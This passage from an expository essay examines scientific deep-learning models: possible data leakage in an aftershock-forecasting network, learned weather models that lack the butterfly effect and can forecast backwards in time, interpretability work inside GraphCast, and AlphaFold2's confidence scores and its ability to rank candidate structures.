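The data scientist Rajiv Shah made a different criticism, that the aftershock network may have benefited from *data leakage*. This occurs when training gives a model information about the test answers that it would not have in real use, which makes its test score too high. In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Shah (2019) reported that the network had a much higher AUC on its test data than on its training data, when models usually do better on the examples they learned from. In an online repository, *aftershocks issues*, he also reported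 similar results after training on 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million, and pointed to a possible leak in how the team had divided the data.

*Nature* declined to issue a correction, saying the team mainly wanted insight into the natural world and was less concerned with the algorithm's design. DeVries and Meade replied that they were earthquake scientists and had achieved that goal. Shah answered that the insights depended on the quality of the modelling.

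DeVries and colleagues kept all the slip models of a given mainshock together in either the training data or the test data, which prevents the most obvious leak. But two mainshocks can occur near each other within a year, as the Joshua Tree and Landers earthquakes did in California in 1992. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, some of the same aftershocks can appear in both.

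The test earthquakes may just have been easier, so a test score higher than the training score doesn't prove a leak. The network's AUC was 0.765 for one earthquake in Taiwan and 0.956 for one in Japan, so a random choice of mainshocks could considerably affect the score. Mignan told Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", but overfitting would normally produce a higher score on the training data.

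The simple stress measures are the best evidence that leakage did not cause most of the network's score. They involve no training, so test answers cannot leak into them, yet they reach 0.847 on the same test data. Leakage could account for at most the network's tiny lead over them.

*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) criticises a later earthquake benchmark that gives a clearer example. The benchmark's designers cut a record of Japanese earthquakes into month-long pieces and assigned them alternately to training and testing. A model could therefore learn from the aftershocks of an earthquake and then "forecast" the weeks before them. The designers also left out the months around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as an outlier, although forecasts matter most after such earthquakes.

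### Discovery without explanation

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede uses the aftershock network as an example of how scientists can learn from a model they do not understand. Duede relies on an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they establish whether the ideas are true. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, and nobody has to explain the dream if experiments support the hypothesis. Duede argues that a network's opacity is likewise harmless if scientists use the network only for ideas about where to look.

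Duede's other example is from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to its signature, an algebraic property, and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The researchers identified the three geometric quantities that most affected its predictions, used them to formulate a conjecture, corrected the conjecture when they found counterexamples, and proved the result. The proof doesn't mention the network, and its validity doesn't depend on it.

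The aftershock study fits part of this account. Anyone can calculate the maximum shear stress and test it against the earthquake record without the network, so the network's opacity is no reason to doubt that the measure predicts well. But Duede also writes that geophysicists had not considered the three quantities relevant, while DeVries and colleagues cite earlier studies that had used shear stress and related measures, and describe only the sum of absolute values as new. According to Mignan and Broccardo, members of the same team had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 with these simple measures in 2017. The network seems to have drawn attention to measures its designers already had.

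The network may have been more useful as a check on the simple measure. If a flexible model with thousands of parameters can hardly improve on that measure, the measure probably captures most of the information in the inputs about where aftershocks occur. This inference doesn't require understanding the network, though a result from a single architecture is weak evidence for it.

Duede's further claim that the improved theory helps to explain aftershocks is harder to accept. A stress measure can predict aftershocks well just because it is high near the fault, as the model based on distance and slip suggests. The shaking from a mainshock is also strongest near the fault, and Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, notes that this shaking triggers aftershocks even in stress shadows. Mignan suspects that Coulomb stress would score about 0.85 if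 the calculation assumed that the mainshock had released all the existing stress in the region, but calls this speculation. Testing a measure against more earthquakes can justify using it to predict, but it won't show which of these processes causes aftershocks.

Duede does not extend the argument to cases in which the network's output is itself the finding, such as a predicted protein structure, or the basis of an important decision, such as a public aftershock forecast. Emergency planners need to know whether this week's forecast is right, and they have no separate theory to check it against. Duede thinks good scores on test data usually fall short of the justification a scientific discipline requires. Earthquake forecasters, however, give considerable weight to such scores, which is closer to the reliabilist view of trust.

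### Forecasts that people rely on

Government agencies in California, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland have adopted a statistical model called ETAS, in which every earthquake can trigger others. In its simplest form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k(mⱼ) g(t − tⱼ)

where μ is now a constant background rate and the sum covers all past earthquakes. The factor k increases with an earthquake's magnitude mⱼ, and g decreases with the time since it happened, roughly as Omori found. A seismologist can delete one earthquake's term and see what the model predicts without it. Stockman and colleagues write that seismologists commonly accept ETAS as a misspecified model, partly because it spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions. Agencies use it anyway, and it has done consistently well in forecasting trials.

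When Stockman and colleagues compared five neural networks with ETAS on Californian earthquakes, none beat it overall. The networks did worst after large earthquakes, probably because they did not use magnitudes, and some used only the 20 most recent events. They did better in quiet periods, when the real background rate varies but the ETAS rate stays constant.

Later networks have narrowed the gap, and some outperform ETAS on particular measures. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, gave a network the output of ETAS as an extra input. The combined model predicted the timing of earthquakes better than either ETAS or a network alone, but it did not consistently predict magnitudes better than a standard statistical law. Such small gains need careful checking. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse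 Earthquake Counts* (2026) describes several pitfalls, including an ETAS baseline fitted to a different catalogue and an average score that hid a network's worse results in quiet weeks.

Zhu reports a larger improvement with QuakeGen, a network that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a map of expected aftershocks. Its inputs are the earthquakes of the previous month and the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks. Zhu tested it on 80 mainshocks from 2024 and 2025 against the model behind the US Geological Survey's public forecasts. Over the month after a typical mainshock, QuakeGen gave the places where aftershocks occurred about 5 times the probability that a uniform map would, compared with 2.7 times for the Survey's model. In southern California, Zhu compared it with ETAS instead, and QuakeGen did only slightly better. It underestimated the number of aftershocks of the magnitude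 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake, the largest in the test. The network is least reliable for great earthquakes, where forecasts matter most, because the training data contain few of them.

QuakeGen's task was harder than the one a single neuron had solved, because it had to predict how many aftershocks would occur in each place from very early data. After the 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, the aftershocks followed a line about 150 kilometres long. QuakeGen reproduced the line, while the Survey's model spread the aftershocks over a broad circle. But a short formula might reproduce the line too if it measured distance from the whole rupture, as Mignan and Broccardo's did. Zhu acknowledges that measuring from the rupture sharpens forecasts, but adds that a model of the rupture is rarely available in the first hours. Zhu did not test QuakeGen against a simple model that had this information,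 so it is unclear whether the network has found a pattern too complicated for a formula or has only inferred the fault's location early.

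## Weather forecasts that are skilful but not fully physical

Seismologists have no equations for predicting where aftershocks will occur, but for decades meteorologists have forecast the weather by solving equations for the atmosphere on computers. Learned weather models now beat those forecasts on many common measures, although most contain none of the equations. Researchers can therefore check how much known physics an accurate network reproduces. They have found that some of the best models get basic features of the atmosphere wrong, which may be part of why they forecast so well.

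### Two ways to step the atmosphere forward

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid around the globe. A program uses the laws of motion and heat to work out how fast each of these is changing, calculates their values a few minutes later, and repeats the process. The grid is too coarse to represent individual clouds and gusts, so modellers add *parameterisations*, approximate formulas for the average effect of small processes on each grid cell.

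A learned model takes the same kind of starting state but jumps much further in each step:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, N is a deep network and Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as its next input. A ten-day forecast takes ten steps of 24 hours, whereas PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, takes 720 steps of 20 minutes. The training data are typically about 40 years of ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model.

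*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based models and have outperformed them on forecasts of up to ten days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs its own learned model, AIFS, in its regular service. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned model that has produced live forecasts since June 2025. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of a storm's path are as accurate as those the best global models make over a day later.

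The best learned models still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for the starting state of each forecast, as Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. The learned models would therefore get worse if the physics-based ones did.

### Predicting last week's weather

The equation for a learned model does not require time to run forward. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, loss and data. In each pair, one network learned to predict the next day's weather from today's, and the other the previous day's, which the researchers call *backcasting*.

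They scored both with a correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal, here for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about 5.5 kilometres up. Suppose this height is 30 metres above normal at one place, 60 metres below normal at a second and exactly normal at a third, while the forecast was 60 above, 30 below and 30 above. The correlation is

(60 × 30 + 30 × 60 + 30 × 0)/√((60² + 30² + 30²)(30² + 60²)) = 0.73

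Meteorologists conventionally count a forecast as skilful while this number stays above 0.6. The forward network was skilful for 9.1 days and the backward one for 6.5.

Backcasting should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. In the heated rod described earlier, each cell's new temperature is half its old one plus a quarter of each neighbour's, so a pattern of alternating warm and cool cells shrinks about 15-fold at every step. Running the rod backwards magnifies that pattern by the same factor, so an error of a thousandth of a degree in it grows to more than 3 degrees after three steps. A smooth pattern with one warm region in the middle shrinks by only 7 per cent a step, so an error in it stays small in either direction.

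A program that solves realistic equations backwards fails in the same way, with the finest patterns growing fastest. A skilful backcast therefore seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, which stops mixed coffee and milk from separating again. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also got skilful backcasts from networks trained on PlaSim output, so the result doesn't come from a peculiarity of ERA5. With both datasets, the past was still harder to predict than the future, especially in the tropics, where mixing and friction are stronger.

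### The missing butterfly effect

Small errors in the starting state eventually ruin any weather forecast. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, because they begin in small, quick motions such as the updraughts of a thunderstorm and then spread to larger ones. This limits how far better measurements can extend a forecast. If the first tenfold improvement gained four days, the next two days, the next one day, and so on, no amount of improvement could gain more than eight days in total. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which errors of every size grow at the same rate. If errors doubled every day, for example, making them a thousand times smaller would gain ten days, and better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

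A researcher can test for it by starting a model many times from slightly different states and measuring how fast the winds diverge. In PlaSim and in ICON, a physics-based model that the German Weather Service uses, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models they grew slowly, at the same rate as larger ones. Tobias Selz and George Craig had reported this for a learned model in 2023, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found it in every network they trained on ERA5 or PlaSim, both forwards and backwards in time. The networks were still chaotic, but only in the ordinary sense that small differences grow over time.

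This kind of test can easily mislead, because rounding errors in a graphics processor can look like rapidly growing disturbances in the weather. The researchers therefore used higher-precision arithmetic and checked that identical starting states gave identical forecasts.

### Eight slow variables and 256 fast ones

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspected that the missing butterfly effect, the skilful backcasts and the good forecasts all resulted from *coarse-graining*, the loss of small and fast motions from the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, and a network trained on 24-hour steps gets no data from the hours in between.

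Nobody can train a network on the complete atmosphere to test this idea, so they used a miniature one, the Lorenz 96 system, which has eight slow variables arranged in a ring. Each slow variable X is coupled to 32 fast ones, written Y, which fluctuate about ten times as quickly and by smaller amounts. With the standard settings, the equation for a slow variable is

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (Yᵢ,₁ + … + Yᵢ,₃₂)

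The first term carries disturbances around the ring, −Xᵢ acts like friction, 20 is a constant push, and the last term is the effect of the fast variables. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather, and the program that solves the equations advances about 36 minutes per step.

The researchers trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss. Half saw only the slow variables and half saw all 264. Within each half, the networks learned in steps of 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours, and ran either forwards or backwards. The two extremes behaved very differently:

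| | Slow variables only, 6-hour steps | All variables, 36-minute steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error for the slow variables | small | about 7 times larger |
| Backcasts | skilful | blow up |
| Growth of tiny errors | same rate for every size | faster for smaller errors |

The first network behaves like the learned weather models, and the second like the equations. In the true system, errors in the slow variables grow quickly because errors in the fast ones keep adding to them. A network that is given only the slow variables can still learn the average effect of the fast ones, as if it had its own parameterisation, but it has no fast variables in which an error could start. Its errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly. Backcasting works for a similar reason. As with the smooth pattern on the rod, little remains in the data that has to be magnified.

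All 12 networks minimised the same squared error, yet those trained on nearly complete data showed something very like the butterfly effect. This also counts against a rival explanation, that the effect disappears because networks that minimise average error tend to predict a blurred average of possible futures. The researchers found this without interpreting any weights, by changing only the training data.

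### From 24-hour steps to one-hour steps

The same change is possible, at least in part, in a real weather model. Pangu-Weather, one of the first learned models to rival physics-based forecasts, was released as four separate networks that step forward 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour network for as much of the forecast as possible and the others only for the remaining hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own.

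As the steps got shorter, small errors grew faster and more like those in ICON. With one-hour steps, they grew first at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones, as expected from the physics. But the forecasts got much worse, staying skilful for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, compared with 9.3 days with 24-hour steps.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Lorenz 96. A ten-day forecast takes 240 one-hour steps instead of ten 24-hour steps, so a network's own errors have more chances to build up, as they did in the networks that predicted orbits. Taking more steps was not enough to produce the butterfly effect in Lorenz 96, where networks given only the slow variables still behaved much like the weather models at the shortest step. Pangu-Weather may be different. Its one-hour network became unstable near the poles, which the researchers excluded from their main measure,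 and it produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. Its early errors also did not always grow fastest where it was raining, whereas in physics-based models they do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the behaviour only "butterfly-like".

Coarse-graining may also help explain why learned forecasting works at all. An older method was to search the records for a day that resembled today and see what happened next. One estimate was that this would require 10³⁰ years of records, but networks work with 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the old estimates assumed faster error growth than applies to the networks, though they add that networks also interpolate much better than a search for the nearest match.

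Physicists have long left out some physics on purpose. Many weather models use equations that exclude sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. Learned models' omission of small, fast motions is harder to defend as an idealisation, because these motions do affect the weather and nobody chose which of their effects to keep. The omission does suit forecasts of large weather systems a few days ahead. Like the orbit networks, these models bear on the debate about whether gaining accuracy means losing understanding, but here the more physical network was less accurate, even though it learned from more detailed data.

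### Storms the networks had never seen

A model that has learned only the usual course of the weather might fail when something unusual happens. Meteorologists call an event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong cyclones from a model's training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another had no tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 (the top three categories on a five-point scale), and others lacked these cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific.

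All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so a global test score would not have shown how they differed on strong storms. Sun and colleagues tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it did not generalize from them to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong storms in one ocean did better on storms in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in the other.

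On 16 April 2024, a storm in the United Arab Emirates dropped 144 millimetres of rain on Dubai Airport, as much as the airport normally gets in a year and a half (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that the storm produced about twice as much rain as any in the training data for that region. The learned model GraphCast nevertheless forecast it accurately eight days ahead, while another, FuXi, predicted too little rain.

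Sun and colleagues attribute GraphCast's success to *translocation*, meaning that the model had learned from similar storms elsewhere in the world. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) adds that this may work only when the training data contain good analogues. Both results fit this explanation, because Dubai's rain was unprecedented locally but had precedents elsewhere, while the cyclone network was trained on no strong storms from any region. Physical laws hold everywhere, which justifies applying what was learned in one region to another, so translocation is some evidence that the networks have learned more than a list of local patterns.

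Learned models still have difficulty with extremes that have no analogue. In a study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, published in April 2026, physics-based models did better than learned ones on record-breaking extremes. Learned models can also do worse on events that are unusual in ways other than strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

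### How physical the forecasts look

Many of these tests used models that produce a single forecast. Newer models produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the prediction is. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. The best, FGN, gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be scored in 2025. Its advantage was larger near cyclones than across the whole globe, even though cyclones are rare in the training data.

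However, FGN predicted peak winds that were too weak, as did GenCast, another learned ensemble. This may come from the training data, ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds.

Chalumeau and colleagues also checked the relationship between a cyclone's winds and the pressure at its centre, which tends to be lower when the winds are stronger. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for ECMWF's analysis of the actual weather, where −1 would mean that storms with stronger winds always had lower pressure. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so its loss did not require wind and pressure to be consistent with each other. The model seems to have learned the relationship because it helps predict each variable, though the researchers caution that this does not reveal a mechanism.

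Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made many more checks of this sort in *ExtremePhysBench*. They selected 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and cyclones from 2022 to 2025 and calculated 25 physical quantities, such as how fast winds bring moisture into a region or how much warmer a cyclone's core is than its surroundings. They compared each quantity in the forecast with the same quantity in ERA5 and turned the error E into a score:

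score = 100 × e^(−(E/S)²)

S is a fixed tolerance for each quantity. An error half as large as S scores 78, and one equal to S scores 37.

Six learned models had overall scores between 36 and 46, while the US weather service's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) scored 27. The comparison favours the learned models because they started from ERA5 and the researchers scored them against it, while GFS started from its own estimate of the weather. When the researchers scored GFS against its own estimates instead, its score rose only to 30. This did not remove the difference in starting states, and Wang and colleagues do not conclude that learned models are generally more physical. A high score also shows only that a forecast resembles ERA5, which the networks were trained to match.

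The benchmark is more informative about differences between learned models. For the storm Meari, the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10 per cent for each of 15 standard variables, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. Across all the rainstorms, GraphCast scored best on the amount of water vapour in the air, and another network, FengWu, scored best on how the wind delivered it. A forecaster who looked only at the error in each variable would miss these differences.

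Other physical relationships are harder to see in a forecast, such as the atmosphere's net transfer of energy from smaller motions to larger ones. Chen and colleagues looked for this transfer in four learned ensembles, all started from the weather of 26 June 2021. Three purely learned models had about the right amount of energy at each scale but did not show the expected transfer between scales. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves physical equations for large motions and uses a network for small ones, did show the transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales. The result comes from a single starting date, but it suggests that a model can produce realistic atmospheric states without reproducing the processes that lead to them.

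### Changing features inside GraphCast

These tests treat the models as black boxes. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) instead intervened inside GraphCast, which represents the weather with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any point. Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette had trained this autoencoder in 2025 and found features that correspond to tropical cyclones and the seasons.

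Gu and Last also found features with no obvious meaning that stay attached to particular points of the mesh. To identify them, they rotated the weather around the globe, so that a storm over Florida might appear over Africa. A feature that responds to storms should move with the storm, but six features stayed where they were. Removing one of them increased the error in the two-day forecast of the 500 hPa level's height by 1.5 metres, or 19 per cent. Removing another feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect.

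GraphCast's accuracy therefore depends partly on something that has no counterpart in the atmosphere. This doesn't make the model wrong, since physics-based models also have grids and bookkeeping with no physical counterpart. But people designed that bookkeeping and can explain what it does. Gu and Last suggest that the mesh features may help carry information between regions, but a first test found a negligible effect. Most of the other mesh features mattered less.

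Gu and Last also studied features that do seem physical. GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly cyclones intensify, so they changed two features that are active in strong storms, one associated with convection (rising air) and one with rotation near the ground. If a feature had a value of 2 on calm days and 6 in a storm, they could reduce it to 2 or double the excess to make it 10. Returning either feature to its calm value weakened seven cyclones, by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for rotation. Changing unrelated features had almost no effect, even though they were active about as often.

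Amplifying the features made the storms stronger. With the best setting for each storm, the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51 per cent. But a forecaster can't know the best setting until the storm is over. When Gu and Last chose each storm's setting from the other six storms, the gain disappeared:

| Method | Median error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 |
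| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Average error of the other six storms added back | 2.3 |

The problem was that the best setting differed between storms. For Typhoon Haishen, the best setting halved the error from 4.9 to 2.4 hPa, but the setting that suited the other storms increased it to 12.9 hPa. The rotation feature kept its advantage because the strongest setting tested suited nearly every storm.

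The last row is a standard statistical correction that uses no information from inside the network, and it did slightly better than either feature. It had an advantage because Gu and Last fitted it only on storms that intensified rapidly. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the improvement came from making weak storms stronger. They measured all these errors against ERA5, whose central pressures for the seven storms were more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly would still be far from the real storm.

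The experiments show that the two features affect how GraphCast's storms develop, but not that the features represent convection or rotation, because those labels are based on statistical association. As with the linear probes of the orbit networks, a feature can correlate with a physical quantity without the model using it as that quantity.

### Understanding a model by its components

Physics-based climate models are also too complicated for anyone to follow in full, yet scientists often find out why they go wrong. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding a model. *Instrumental* understanding is knowing how well the model performs. *Statistical* understanding is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs, which a heat map can provide. *Component-level* understanding is being able to attribute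 a success or failure to a particular part of the model.

In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues noticed that several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat northward in part of the Southern Hemisphere, where heat should flow towards the South Pole. They suspected that clouds were the cause, because the models differed in how clouds affected sunlight and heat. When they replaced the models' figures for that effect with observed ones, the implied heat flow was in the right direction.

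A more recent case involved CESM2, an American climate model that warmed too much in response to greenhouse gases. The fault did not show up in standard simulations, but the model became unstable when researchers simulated the last ice age. The problem went away when they restored the previous version of the component that handles cloud droplets and ice crystals. This led them to find errors in the values for the concentrations of those particles.

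The components of a climate model interact so strongly that the model's behaviour is not simply the sum of theirs, and O'Loughlin and colleagues do not claim that anyone understands a whole model by removing a component and seeing what changes. But doing so is often enough to repair the model, much as physicists traced the failures of van der Waals's equation to its averaging.

O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that learned models can allow the same kind of understanding, and give three examples. In one, Tom Beucler and colleagues added layers to a convection network that force its outputs to conserve energy and water. An unconstrained network was more accurate in a climate like the training data, but the constrained network did better in one 4 kelvin warmer. The added layers explain why the constrained network's outputs conserve energy, but the rest of the network is as opaque as before. A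 third network, whose loss function penalised violations of these conservation laws without preventing them, also did well in the warmer climate.

A second example is the repair of FourCastNet, whose early version became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its designers traced this to a component that broke the weather map into waves as if opposite edges of the map were joined. The east and west edges do meet on a globe, but joining the north and south edges makes a wind that blows over the North Pole reappear at the South Pole. The designers replaced the component with one suited to a sphere, and the model then remained stable in forecasts of up to a year.

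In the first two examples, people had built the component for a purpose before training began. The third example is closer to the audit of GraphCast. Researchers found groups of units in an image-generating network that produced trees or doors, and could add or remove trees by turning the units up or down. Gu and Last's features partly pass this test, since suppressing them weakens storms. But nobody can observe the correct value of a GraphCast feature, whereas Gleckler and colleagues could replace the models' cloud effects with observed ones because both were values of the same quantity.

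Understanding the networks' components would also not have revealed why the butterfly effect was absent. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced its absence to the training data, and networks with identical components differed in whether they showed the effect. Researchers looking for a fault in a physics-based model mainly check the equations and the program that solves them, but with a learned model they also have to check the data, because inspecting the finished network may not reveal what the data left out. Building in physics has not solved this problem, since the hybrid model NeuralGCM also lacks the butterfly effect.

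### Climates with no record

Weather forecasters can tolerate much of this opacity because they find out within days whether they were right. But climate scientists want to know what would happen under conditions nobody has observed, such as twice as much carbon dioxide. In a physics-based model, they can change the amount of carbon dioxide in the component that calculates radiation and leave everything else alone. A typical learned weather model predicts the combined effects of radiation, wind, clouds and rain in a single six-hour step. Beucler and colleagues therefore propose that a learned climate model at least have separate inputs for greenhouse gases and other causes of climate change, so that scientists can vary each independently.

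Giving a model separate inputs is not enough for it to learn their separate effects if the data never varied them separately. The historical record contains only one course of global warming, during which greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use all changed together. In a first systematic comparison of learned climate models, several reproduced the main features of the atmosphere since 1979 and its response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. However, some underestimated past warming, and the models disagreed when researchers warmed the whole sea surface evenly in the simulations.

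Researchers can train networks on simulations of many possible climates, but the networks then learn how the simulator responds, which may differ from how the Earth responds. Scientists cannot check physics-based models against an unobserved climate either, and the models still give different estimates of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Their advantage is that scientists can trace part of the difference to how each model represents clouds.

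## Protein structures and tests for learned physics

Biologists can check a predicted protein structure in the laboratory, whereas climate scientists cannot check a prediction about a climate that has never existed. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, and most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented AlphaFold2, a deep network that usually predicts this shape almost as accurately as an experiment could measure it. Knowing the shape is different from knowing how and why the chain folds into it, and researchers still disagree about how much AlphaFold2 and its successors have learned about the physics of folding.

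Physics can in principle answer both questions, because a protein generally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. A program could calculate the energy of every possible shape and pick the lowest, but the forces are hard to model accurately enough and there are far too many shapes. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes.

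### Contacts from evolutionary records

AlphaFold2 avoids this search. Its main inputs are the protein's amino-acid sequence and an *alignment*, which lists the sequences of related proteins with their corresponding positions lined up. It can also use *templates*, the known structures of up to four relatives. It outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

An alignment can reveal which parts of the folded chain touch. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 47. A mutation that makes position 12 negative would push the two apart and might damage the protein, unless position 47 also becomes positive. Now suppose that 60 of 100 related proteins have a positive 12 and a negative 47, and the other 40 have the reverse. None has the same charge at both positions, but about 48 would if the positions had changed independently.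 The two positions therefore probably touch, and we can infer this without calculating any forces. The correlation results from the contact, so it can reveal a protein's shape without explaining it, just as a shadow can reveal a flagpole's height.

Inside the network, a table holds an entry for every pair of amino acids, and 48 successive blocks update it along with the alignment. The designers built in some geometry. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C are at most 9 apart, so the network updates each pair using the other two sides of such triangles. (An ångström, or Å, is a tenth of a nanometre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

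A final module places the amino acids in space, starting them all at the same point and letting them separate from their neighbours in the chain as they move. Neither is possible in a real protein, so these stages do not show how it folds. A *force field*, a set of equations for the forces between atoms, is applied only at the end to correct the bonds, and Jumper and colleagues found that this step does not improve accuracy.

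### A confidence score for every amino acid

In 2020 the team entered AlphaFold2 in CASP14, a blind contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet released. AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

The network also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances from that amino acid to others nearby will match experiment. The true score is the average of the shares of those distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the shares are 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent, the score is 77.5.

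Jumper and colleagues compared predicted and true scores for 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was

true score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

so chains with a predicted score of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which means that individual chains could still be noticeably better or worse than their scores. An independent assessment of a later contest, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), found that such estimates had become more reliable. But Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara (2025), in *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning*, point out that badly modelled regions sometimes receive high confidence.

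This is the kind of trust that computational reliabilists describe, because it rests on checks against independent experiments. Users depend heavily on the score because most predictions have no experimental structure to be checked against. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* contains over 260 million predictions, while experimenters had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins by 2021. However, the score's calibration may not hold for proteins unlike those in the test, or for proteins with more than one shape.

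### Recognising a good structure

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold2 had learned something like an energy function and needed the alignment only to find the right region among the many possible shapes. They used "energy" to mean a function that is best near the real structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is, rather than a literal free energy.

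To test this, they withheld the related sequences and gave the network a protein's own sequence with a candidate structure, or *decoy*, as the template. They removed the decoy's amino-acid identities and most of its side-chain atoms so that the network could not infer the sequence from the template. If the network had learned which shapes suit which sequences, it should be more confident about better decoys.

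They did this for 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, and scored each decoy by combining the network's confidence with how closely its output matched the decoy. The average rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network designed for the task, and 0.760 for Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function. AlphaFold2 predicted the same proteins badly when it had no template or alignment, so it could identify good structures that it could not find without that help.

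Some of the 133 structures may have been in AlphaFold2's training data, but the method also beat all its rivals on the CASP14 proteins, which were new. Even so, a network might rank structures well by learning what proteins usually look like, without learning any physics. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) found that AlphaFold's scores correlated with how strongly various proteins bind to one called LC8, but the researchers thought that any learned energy function probably resembles the natural one only near its low points.

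### Proteins with two folds

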